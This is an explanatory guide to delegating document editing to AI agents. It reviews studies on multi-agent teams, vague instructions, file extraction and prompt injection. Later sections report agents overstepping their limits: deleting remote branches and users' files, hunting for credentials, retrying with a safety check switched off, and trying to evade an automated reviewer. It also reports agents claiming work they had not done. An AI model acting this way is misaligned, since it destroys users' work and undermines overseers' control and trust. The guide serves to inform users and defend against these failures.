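In August, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested what happens when two agents each hold half the facts. They wrote 32 tasks that one model could usually solve with all the information, such as finding a path, answering questions about relationships or satisfying a set of constraints. They then divided the facts so that neither half was enough, gave the halves to two copies of the same model and let them exchange messages. A program scored every answer from 0 to 1, over 50 runs per task. The tax is the difference between the two average scores:

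tax = score of one agent with all the facts − score of two agents with half each

If a single agent scores 0.9 and a pair scores 0.6, the pair loses 0.3, or a third of the single agent's score. Across 11 models from seven providers, the weakest lost roughly half their score when working in pairs. Stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost less but still scored lower in pairs than alone. The loss was largest on spatial tasks, probably because one wrong step spoils the rest of a path.

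The failures came more from the agents' conversations than from faulty reasoning. Agents stated things that neither set of facts supported, didn't ask their partner for missing information, answered before combining both sets of facts, or accepted an answer without working through it again. Instructions that targeted all four habits recovered a substantial part of the loss. A user who has to divide a job can give similar instructions, telling each agent to cite its source, ask for missing information, list the combined facts before drawing a conclusion and recalculate any result it receives.

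Sun and colleagues did not give the single agent and the pair equal compute. The single agent gave one answer and could revise it once, while the pair could exchange up to 50 messages. This probably favoured the pair, which makes its losses more striking. But the tasks were small enough for one agent, so the experiment measured the harm from splitting information without giving a team any chance to benefit from it. The results are weak evidence about jobs too large for one context window.

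Other work also finds a large loss, and it doesn't support the hope that better models will remove it. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them work on a task together. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where they gave up nothing by helping a partner, and found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

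The other test, from October, added a user. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models from OpenAI, Google and the open-weight Qwen family. They compared a single agent with a team made from the same model, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent worked with the database and a third advised on company policy.

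The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). The team lost by 13 and 22 points in two combinations where the rule from Kim and colleagues predicted that a team would help because the single agent succeeded less than 45% of the time. The one clear gain in the study, of 10 points, appeared only when the researchers changed the model that played the customer.

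Yang and Shi controlled compute more strictly, although they did not make it equal. For each combination, they capped the team at four times the number of output tokens that covered three quarters of the single agent's conversations. The single agent had no cap. The typical team conversation still used about 3 to 6 times as many tokens as the typical single-agent conversation, so the teams did worse despite using more compute. About a third of the team conversations reached the cap, and those accounted for 74% of the teams' average shortfall. When Yang and Shi removed the cap in the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, one team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still lost by 10 points.

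Splitting up the roles didn't clearly protect the database either. The teams made 43 wrongful changes and the single agents made 55, a difference that could easily be chance. But the teams failed to make a necessary change 268 times, compared with 126 times for the single agents.

However, the team had a serious design fault. Its orchestrator was never given the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's orders exactly as written. A correction raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it. A better-designed team would probably have lost by less. But real teams could have the same fault, because whoever divides a job has to work out what each agent needs to know. A single agent avoids this problem.

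Customers in this study revealed what they wanted as the conversation went on, so the orchestrator could not divide the job in advance. An agent revising a contract has much the same problem when a lawyer answers its questions halfway through.

### Three document jobs

Several agents are most useful for gathering facts from many files. Suppose a company wants the end date, notice period and liability cap from each of 40 long supplier contracts. Four subagents can take ten contracts each, work from the same list of fields, and return every value with the file and clause it came from. An orchestrator should then compare the results. Joining them without comparison is the independent architecture, which did worst on average in the scaling study. Related files should go to the same subagent, because otherwise one may report a contract's end date while another reads the amendment that changed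 it.

Short files may not justify using several agents. Forty 600-word letters come to about 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of one annual report. A single agent can go through them one at a time and save each result to a table, at a fraction of what several agents would cost.

It is better to have one agent make all the revisions to a contract, because a change to one clause can affect others. Changing the payment period from 30 to 45 days, for example, may also affect the interest clause, the right to suspend work and the grounds for termination. If separate agents edit those clauses at the same time, each can produce sensible wording that contradicts the others. One agent can revise a long contract in stages, making targeted changes and keeping the definitions and a list of earlier decisions in its context. Length is still the best argument for splitting the work, since GPT 5.4 lost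 much more content from longer documents in DELEGATE-52. A second agent is useful for checking the finished revision, preferably with permission to read both versions but not edit either.

A report with independent chapters falls between the two, and the choice depends largely on whether the chapters really are independent. Market conditions in Asia and in Europe are a good split because they need different sources and neither chapter has to wait for the other. Each agent should research and write its own chapter, since passing research from one agent to another for writing can lose information. The user should settle the currency, the reporting year and the main definitions before the agents start, or each agent will choose its own. A chapter that compares the two regions has to wait until both are finished, and one agent should then write the summary with the complete chapters in its context.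 For a short report, a single agent writing the chapters in order will probably be cheaper and more consistent.

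## Giving instructions and source files

An agent works only from the request, the files and its standing instructions. It lacks the background of a colleague who has worked on an annual report for years and knows which spreadsheet is final and which sentences the lawyers have approved. An editing instruction therefore has to specify what to edit, what change to make, what must stay the same, which source is authoritative, and when the agent should stop and ask.

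### Rewriting a vague request

"Update the figures in section 3" leaves most of this open. A usable version might read:

> In "Annual report draft.docx", replace the six 2026 sales figures in section 3, including those in the table. Write them in millions of dollars with one decimal place, as now. Take the values from the "Final" column on the Summary sheet of "Sales 2026.xlsx". Leave all other text, figures, comments and formatting unchanged. If a value is missing, or a new figure makes another statement in the report wrong, tell me instead of fixing it. When you finish, list each old value, new value and source cell.

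| Addition | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Six 2026 sales figures, including those in the table | The agent updates the paragraphs but forgets the table, or overwrites last year's figures |
| Millions of dollars, one decimal place | "4,612,380" appears among figures such as "4.1 million" |
| The "Final" column on the Summary sheet | The agent copies a forecast or an earlier draft |
| Everything else unchanged | The agent also rewords sentences or tidies the layout |
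| List missing values and conflicts | The agent guesses a value, or rewrites other sections to fit |
| List old values, new values and cells | The user has to search for the changes before she can check them |

The rule about conflicts is needed because the numbers in a report depend on each other. For example, the new sales total may make a 12% growth rate in the summary wrong. An agent told to leave everything else alone will keep the error, while one told to keep the report consistent may rewrite sentences the user never meant to change. If the agent lists the conflict instead, the user can decide how to resolve it.

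Agents fail in different ways depending on which part of an instruction is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting access rights or writing a report from a log, and wrote seven versions of each. One was complete, and the others removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and respected all its constraints.

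Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 12.5% without the goal and 19.4% without the context. They also used 55% more tokens when the context was missing, probably because they had to search for the right source. Most of these runs left the task unfinished, which a user would probably notice. Missing constraints are more dangerous. Without them, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but every agent that finished had broken a constraint, so no run succeeded.

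That zero is partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers judged agents by limits that nobody had told the agents about and gave them tools that made those limits easy to break. But the pattern is still a good reason to follow the advice of Huang and colleagues, who recommend stating the permitted operations and data first, then the required result, then the inputs. In an editing request, the main constraint is what must stay unchanged, which is easy to omit because it seems obvious.

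### Pointing to an example

Some details are tedious to spell out, and users would rather write "make this table look like the others". In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can work from such a request. They collected real Word documents from the web, picked an object in each, such as a table, chart or paragraph, and reset its formatting to the defaults. The agent had to restore the original formatting. Every document still contained at least one other object of the same type with exactly that formatting, which the agent could use as a reference.

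The researchers wrote three instructions for each of 280 edits. A descriptive instruction listed every change, a referential one named an object to match, and an inferential one named only the object to fix, with directions to work out the rest from the document. An edit passed only if every attribute that needed changing ended up correct. A separate preservation check tested for changes to other objects.

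| System | Changes listed | Example named | Agent must infer | Passed preservation check (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 40.7% | 90.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 56.8% | 29.3% | 89.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 43.6% | 25.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.2 | 31.4% | 56.4% | 20.0% | 90.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 41.4% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 55.7% |
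| Kimi CLI, Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 15.4% | 85.1% |
| People using Word | 50.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | not reported |

All six systems did worst when they had to infer the formatting. Four did better when the instructions named an example than when they listed the changes, perhaps because a script can copy settings directly without translating a written description into Word's codes. The other two, both Codex systems, did better with the list.

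Agents often found the right example but copied only some of its attributes. An agent might match a shape's fill and border but ignore the font of the text inside it, or match a table's outline but not the formatting of its cells. Tables had the lowest pass rates. Other agents misread a setting. One that had to produce a plain scatter chart used the code for a scatter chart with lines and markers. Some edited the file's XML directly and damaged it, so Word rejected the file or discarded the changes.

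The people in the test, who had no time limit, also tended to overlook attributes. They got about as many individual attributes right as the best agent (76.9% against 76.4%), but a single omission failed the whole edit. The standard is stricter than most readers would apply, since it counts small spacing differences that few would notice. But the test is also easier than real work in one respect, because real documents often contain no exact example to copy. All the models predate the autumn of 2026, so current ones may do better.

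Better instructions can remove only part of the difficulty. When Ding and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 only to pick a suitable example, it succeeded 81.2% of the time. When they named the example and told it which attributes to copy, its pass rate rose only from 43.6% to 45.4%, so much of the difficulty lay in making the change. Screenshots are a poor check on the result. When given screenshots of the documents before and after the reset, with a list of possible changes, GPT-5.5 found only 35% of the differences.

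A user should still name the example and its page, and mention the parts agents tend to miss, such as text inside shapes, cell margins and column widths. If the document has a named style for the object, asking for that style is simpler, because the style applies a set of attributes at once.

### Whether agents ask or guess

Recent tests suggest that the common closing line "ask me if anything is unclear" is weak protection. In the *AM-Bench* runs with incomplete instructions, agents asked a question only 8.5–10.7% of the time in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering those questions would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing. Agents have little reason to ask about a constraint they don't know exists.

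Even an agent that spots a problem may not stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which contains a single fault. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight kinds of fault, with an average of 28%. In one example, the user wants a briefing based on a slide deck that should be the approved 2024 version. The file's metadata gives the version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025. In 74% of failures where the fault came to light only during the work, the agent had received the evidence but continued.

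Models may fail to ask for clarification partly out of habit. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer it directly in ordinary use. Supplying relevant text made them even less likely to ask for clarification. A user who attaches several files may therefore get fewer questions, even if the files don't make clear what she meant.

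An agent's guesses about missing details are especially hard to notice in a research report. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the less specific versions to three agents that search for sources and write long answers. Most often, the agents did not mention that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued, and those answers were often further from what the user needed. Leaving out the scope (such as the period or place) or replacing technical terms with general ones did the most harm, while leaving out preferences about the answer mattered less. The citations supported the text about as well as they did with the original questions, so a report can be well sourced and still answer the wrong question.

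Coding agents guess too, and their guesses can have lasting effects. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on vague but harmless instructions for managing software systems. The agents went beyond what they should have done in at least one way in 55.8–67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. The quality of their actions fell sharply when they were uncertain about the target, such as which server to change.

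Requiring an agent to ask questions does not solve the problem of unclear requests. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models played people of different ages and backgrounds who requested 74 web tasks in their own words. The nine agents met 44.1% of the requirements on average, compared with 68.9% when they received the original, precise instructions. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the personally worded requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Unclear requests were a smaller problem than mistakes in acting on what the user had said, which occurred in 59.9% of the cases that lost points.

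Telling the agent exactly when to stop is probably more useful than inviting it to ask questions in general. The user can write, "If the contract and the amendment give different dates, make no change and show me both." If she already knows which source should take precedence, she can say so in advance. She can also ask the agent to list every part of the request that has more than one reasonable meaning before it edits anything. This is promising because Su and Cardie found that models recognise ambiguity better when they have to judge it. However, they studied questions and answers, so the value of this step for editing office files is untested.

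### When the agent reads something other than the page

A precise instruction can still fail if the agent and the user are reading different versions of the same file. The user sees what Word or Excel displays, but the agent usually receives text pulled from the file by a program called an extractor. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet that stores a total of 1,000,000 but is formatted to show it in thousands. Excel displays $1,000, while many extractors pass on 1,000,000.

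Li first analysed ten widely used extractors. He examined the code of three to find which parts of an Office file they could read. Then he placed a unique string in each place that might hold text, ran all ten extractors and searched their output for the strings. He found 31 kinds of location where the output of at least one extractor differed from what a person would see in the normal view. In 19 of these, an extractor included text that a person would not see, and in the other 12 it left out visible text.

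He then built five misleading documents and gave each one to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times per system. The files contained no instructions to the model. A system counted as misled if it gave the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy, which happened in 64% of the 400 trials.

| What the system received | Example | Trials misled |
|---|---|---|
| The stored value instead of the displayed one | $1,000 becomes 1,000,000 | 88% |
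| Text hidden from the normal view | A false claim of a security certificate | 65% |
| A hidden fragment joined to a visible word | "Authorized" becomes "unauthorized" | 61% |
| The main text without its footer | A pump's pressure limit disappears | 58% |
| Text boxes in the wrong order | Two parties to a contract swap roles | 50% |

Among the chat assistants, Gemini was wrong every time, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot were wrong 80% of the time, and ChatGPT was wrong 40% of the time. Among the coding agents, the rates were 86% for GitHub Copilot CLI, 82% for Codex, 24% for Claude Code and 22% for Google's Antigravity. The large gap between Claude and Claude Code suggests that how a product reads files matters more than who made it. Claude Code and Antigravity, which were wrong least often, unpacked the file and inspected its parts instead of relying on a standard extraction.

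A further experiment supports this explanation. Li gave three models the extracted text of four of the documents and asked a question about each. The models answered incorrectly in every trial, but when they were given text from a clean version of the same documents, they always answered correctly. A stronger model alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem if it receives the same faulty text.

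The 64% figure is weak evidence about everyday files, because Li designed the documents to mislead and used only one for each kind of mismatch. But ordinary files contain the same features. In a sample of 2,229 public files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes, 56% of Word documents had footers, and 7% of spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a displayed value. Even a spreadsheet that isn't designed to mislead can cause errors. If its heading is "$ thousands" and the stored 1,000,000 is the true amount in dollars, an agent that copies that number into a report table with the same heading will overstate the budget a thousandfold.

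To fix this, Li built Prism, a program that uses the rules of the file format to determine what Office would display and gives the model that text instead. This takes about half a millisecond per document. When the rules don't determine the layout, as with text boxes on a slide, Prism renders the page with two programs, has a model read both images, and flags any disagreement, which takes about 12 seconds. Prism corrected all five original documents and another 28 that Li made to test it. It flagged 2.6% of 193 ordinary files. It does not yet cover charts or print headers in Excel, and Li has not tested the image-reading step on text too small for a person to see.

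Prism is mainly a tool for companies that build document products, but users can take simpler precautions. Before an important edit, they can ask the agent to quote the values it intends to use, with their cells and units, and then check these against the screen. If a footer or text box contains a crucial limit, they can include it in the request. They can also remove speaker notes and hidden content from a copy of a source file, after checking that no formula depends on a hidden sheet. Converting everything to PDF does not guarantee a match, because earlier research found similar mismatches in PDFs.

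### Instructions inside source files

A prompt injection is an instruction to the agent contained in a source file, which is a different problem from a wrong fact like the one in the misleading budget. A supplier's proposal might, for instance, include a sentence telling any AI system to recommend that supplier. A person would recognise the sentence as part of the proposal, or never see it if it was in hidden text. An agent might obey it, and could then produce a biased summary or, if it can send messages, leak confidential files.

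Some agents now resist these attacks well, at least on the web. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios 10 times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

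With automated review on, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Under each product's least restrictive setting, which removed that review, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves for Claude, while Codex relied more on its reviewer to block harmful actions.

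Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, which favoured its own products, though it did not see the scenarios beforehand. The Codex figures may be out of date because OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before publication. The finding of zero successful attacks comes from only 72 different scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of similar attacks, about 4% of such attacks could still work at least once in ten attempts.

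The test also used a browser integration built by Trajectory Labs, not office files, so the results don't show how often a hidden instruction in a Word comment or a spreadsheet would succeed. They also don't measure subtler harm, such as a changed payment term, which a user could reverse if she noticed it. Anthropic's warning that hidden instructions could make its Word add-in alter contract terms is more relevant to that risk.

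When files come from outside the organisation, a cautious user can separate reading from editing. One agent, with no access to email or other documents, reads the supplier's proposal and returns the prices and dates with their page numbers. The user checks these against the proposal, then gives the editing agent only the checked list. It also helps to leave out files that the job doesn't need, since each one could contain a hidden instruction, and irrelevant files increased the damage in DELEGATE-52. It is worth telling the agent to treat source files only as information, but an agent that can mistake text in a document for an instruction may ignore this request too.

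## When an agent does more than it was asked

An agent can do damage even when the request is clear and every source file is trustworthy. It may take a step nobody authorised, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls an overeager action, or misjudge what an authorised step will affect, which the paper calls an honest mistake. The difference matters to users because some precautions work against only one of them.

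### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

An overeager action is a step that an agent takes to help with a task but that the user did not authorise. In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project, stored locally on the programmer's computer or remotely on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

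An honest mistake is an error about what an action will affect. For example, an agent may delete a folder that other people are using because it mistook the folder for its own test copy.

One way to tell an overeager action from an honest mistake is to imagine that the agent had announced the step beforehand. An overeager agent could have accurately said "I will delete these branches from the shared server", and the user could have refused. An agent making an honest mistake would have described the step wrongly. It would say "I will delete my test copy" when it was about to delete something else, and the user would agree. Asking for approval therefore protects well against overeager actions but much less against honest mistakes.

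The log contains several other overeager actions. The office versions below are invented to show how the same behaviour might look in document work.

| Example from Anthropic's log | A comparable action in office work |
|---|---|
| After a login error, the agent searched through settings files for other credentials | Unable to open a protected workbook, the agent searches the user's notes for a password |
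| Told to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Told to update "the budget", it edits the file with the most similar name |
| To share a script for debugging, it prepared to post it on an outside website | To repair a table, it uploads a confidential report to an online converter |
| When a safety check failed, it tried again with the check switched off | When a locked cell blocks a change, it removes the sheet's protection |

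It can be hard to tell an honest mistake from overstepping. In the "cancel my job" case, the agent might have been honestly wrong about whose job it was, but it also acted on a guess instead of asking.

Judging what a user has authorised is difficult even for a model dedicated to the task. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the reviewer let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), which does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. A request to "finalise the contract" is also ambiguous,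 since it could mean correcting typing errors or accepting every tracked change.

Dividing work among agents makes it harder to trace what the user authorized. A subagent receives its instructions from the orchestrator, and to the subagent they look like a user's request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the current supplier contracts, and the orchestrator tells a subagent to "remove the superseded drafts first". The subagent may delete them without exceeding its instructions. The orchestrator overreached when it wrote those instructions, so that is the best point to catch the problem.

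### The deleted lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from the agent saying that it had accidentally deleted the final version of his autumn 2026 syllabus and notes from a 2023 class, and that the files could not be restored. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces the message in Polish translation. Baude wrote on X that he had lost a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps earlier versions.

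Baude's post is a first-hand account, and the agent's message supports it. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the deletion to 4 November and notes that which Claude model was involved and which interface it used to reach the files are not public. The cause is unknown, but it could have been a misread instruction, a fault in the tools or overly broad permissions.

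Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the agent as admitting that it deleted the files "through my own carelessness". This apology does not establish what happened, because an agent's message is not a log of its actions. Its opening words, "You're right to be angry", also suggest that the agent was responding to a complaint.

This was probably an honest mistake, since the first message called the deletion accidental. However, updating page numbers does not require deleting anything, so the agent had probably already gone beyond the task. If it deliberately cleared out files that looked like old drafts, it was being overeager. According to the same message, the agent had checked the pages, found one wrong citation and not edited the notes. If that is accurate, it deleted the files without making any changes to the text.

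The message was also wrong about recovery, perhaps because the agent had no information about the backup. Anyone who gets such a message should stop the agent and check the backups before giving up on the files.

### The 48,000 project files

The September incident is better documented, although it rests on one person's account. A developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analysed historical stock options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test the corrections in the copy, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven repair tasks went well.

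The last task was to rebuild the test copy, which he called the mirror. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes what happened next:

1. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old copy first.
2. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. These ones led to the live project.
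3. The script should have removed the links themselves. Instead, it went through them and deleted the files on the other side.
4. It ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer attributed the remaining 48,218 to the live project.
5. Once the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

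The deletions also reached the folder where Git, a program that records versions of a project, kept its local history. According to InternetUA, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. The developer admitted that he had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

He described all this in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the deletion as an allegation, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of how many files were lost. InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both rely on TechRadar, so they add little support. The account is still plausible because it describes a specific, well-understood programming error. The exact total is less certain, because 48,218 is what remains after subtracting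 the mirror's files, which the developer identified himself, from the script's log.

If the account is right, this was an honest mistake. The agent was asked to rebuild the mirror, and deleting the old version was a reasonable way to do it. The error was treating links as folders. The developer's instruction to leave the originals alone could not prevent this, and a clearer or more forceful version would probably have failed too, because the script was meant to delete only the copy.

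Office workers rarely create junctions, but they use synced folders, which can cause a similar misunderstanding. A folder on a laptop may look like a local copy of a team's contracts, but if it is synced with the team's cloud storage, deleting a contract from the laptop can delete it for everyone.

### Why temporary files are dangerous

Two other incidents from the summer of 2026 follow a similar pattern. In July, OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), most cases occurred when users had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox (a barrier that limits which files a program can reach) or automated review. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder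 by mistake. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake", which is a fair description. His account is stronger evidence than a user's report because OpenAI investigated the cases and acknowledged the fault.

In August, Tom's Hardware reported that an agent had mistaken a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it (*Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*).

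In these two incidents and the September one, the agent was removing something that it treated as temporary. Agents often make working copies, and clearing them away looks like good housekeeping. But deleting a working copy brings the user little benefit, while deleting the wrong folder can cost her months of work. Someone editing documents can therefore avoid much of the risk by adding a few sentences to the request:

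> Do not delete, move or rename any file. Leave your working copies where they are, and list them when you finish.

This instruction should work better than "don't touch the originals", because it doesn't depend on the agent identifying which files are originals. It leaves some clutter, which the user can remove. An agent may still overlook the instruction, and only restricted permissions can enforce it.

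### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The 2025 version tells a model doing long, independent work to stay within a scope of autonomy that it and the user both understand. The scope should cover which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as costs or effects on other people), and when the model has to check in. The model should also control its side effects and tell the user about them.

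The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on judgement during the task. It acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, for instance by making clear, reversible choices. But it asks for special caution about destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

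The constitution also asks Claude to respect the user's right to make her own decisions. Claude can say that it disagrees with how she wants something done, but should then do it her way. In one of the constitution's examples, a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want the content changed. In another, Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, and should point them out but not necessarily fix them. An editing agent would likewise report an outdated growth rate and leave the correction to the user.

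The Model Spec's approach works best when the user has set a scope, but most people who ask for an edit do not set one. Anthropic's approach works better for short requests, but it depends on the model identifying destructive actions. It would not have saved the developer's files, because deleting an outdated test copy seems harmless.

The instructions for Anthropic's automated reviewer are stricter than the constitution. The reviewer must treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and must read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. This suits a reviewer that examines only potentially harmful actions, but an agent could hardly edit a paragraph if it needed the user's approval for every choice of word.

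### How often agents overstep

The deletion stories do not reveal how common such errors are, because nobody knows how many similar jobs ended without trouble. The rate matters a great deal. If p is the chance of a destructive error in one task, the chance of at least one in n independent tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent makes an error in one task out of 10,000, a person who delegates 1,000 tasks a year has about a 10% chance of encountering an error that year. An organisation that delegates 1,000 tasks a day should expect one roughly every ten days. Errors can therefore be rare for each user and still appear regularly in the news.

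Controlled tests can measure how often agents overstep, but the rate depends heavily on the tasks. Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on deliberately vague instructions, and the agents overstepped in more than half of runs. That figure is much too high an estimate for clear requests.

System cards, which are developers' safety reports on new models, cover more ordinary work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and professional computer environments and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. These include unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and getting around controls.

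Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* gives figures from another part of the system card, a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks. Astra drew roughly half as many high-severity flags for misaligned behaviour as Sol. It never tried to get around Codex's automated reviewer, while Sol's rate was 5%. Astra was also much less likely to claim it had completed work it had not done.

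These results are good evidence of improvement from one model to the next, but they are less useful for estimating the risk to a particular document. Halving a rate of one in 100 would still leave a serious problem, while halving a rate of one in a million would make little difference to most users. The flags also cover more than damage to files, and coding at an AI company differs from editing contracts.

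OpenAI has also begun to test whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible to complete by permitted means. According to Fast Company Middle East, the company based this test on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Document agents face the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, if a user asks for a chart from a password-protected workbook, the right response may be for the agent to report that it can't make the chart.

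Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which also covers Fable 5, reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. When Anthropic analysed the model's internal activity, it found signs that the model recognised these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This suggests that overeager actions do not come only from misunderstanding, so a better understanding of the rules may not prevent them.

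Alignment tests also reveal less about honest mistakes than about deliberate overreach. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties, and the incident with the home folder followed in August. The two are consistent because a model with no tendency to exceed its authority can still confuse one folder with another. For document work, the most useful figure would be how often an agent deletes or overwrites a file by mistake in ordinary office tasks, and neither company's headline results include it.

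### Asking too often or too rarely

An agent could avoid nearly all overeager actions by asking before every step, but the user might then finish sooner by editing the document herself, and she would probably stop reading the questions. An agent that never asks takes decisions away from her, even if it damages nothing. Suppose she tells it to cut a report to ten pages and it removes the section on risks. The shorter report may read well, but she should have been the one to decide whether its readers needed that section.

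A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the user would object to an action, h the time she would need to put it right, and c the time it takes her to answer. The agent should ask when

p × h > c

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user needs a file the agent wants to delete, and that recreating it would take ten hours. The expected loss is six minutes, so a question that takes 30 seconds is worth asking. If the user can restore the file from a backup in five minutes, the expected loss falls to three seconds and the question isn't worth asking. Good backups therefore let an agent work with fewer interruptions. When an action can't be reversed, such as emailing a confidential draft to the wrong client, the potential harm is so large that the agent should ask even if the chance of a mistake is tiny.

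Making a system more cautious can catch more overeager actions, but it also tends to block more harmless ones. In Anthropic's tests, a fast filter told to err on the side of blocking stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a second, more careful check cut unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of missed overeager actions to 17%. Anthropic considers this a large improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI's checks can also pause legitimate work.

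A user can set her own limits by listing the few actions the agent must ask about first. For a contract, she might tell it to ask before deleting anything, accepting or rejecting tracked changes, changing a defined term or sending the file to anyone. The agent can make other edits without asking, as long as she can see and reverse them.

The calculation fails for honest mistakes, because the agent has the wrong values for p and h. An agent that mistakes a live folder for a temporary one will see no risk in deleting it. It needs to check the facts before it acts, for example by listing exactly which files a command will delete, with their true locations and the total. In the September incident, the old mirror held 7,332 files, but an accurate list would have shown 55,550.

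## Setting permissions, approvals and backups

An instruction such as "do not delete any file" works only if the agent follows it. A permission is stronger because the harness or the operating system enforces it, even when the agent misunderstands the request. Users can restrict what an agent can access, approve its plan or its individual steps, or leave the approvals to a second model. None of these controls verifies that a new sentence is correct, so users also need a way to restore the old version.

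### Seven ways to limit an agent

| Option | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Any change to the file | The agent misreads the file or passes on confidential text | The user has to make the edits herself |
| Working on a copy | Damage to the original | The user carries errors over from the copy | Extra files, and merging if colleagues edit the original meanwhile |
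| Sandbox | Changes to anything outside the barrier | Damage to anything inside it | Setting it up, and adjusting it for new tools |
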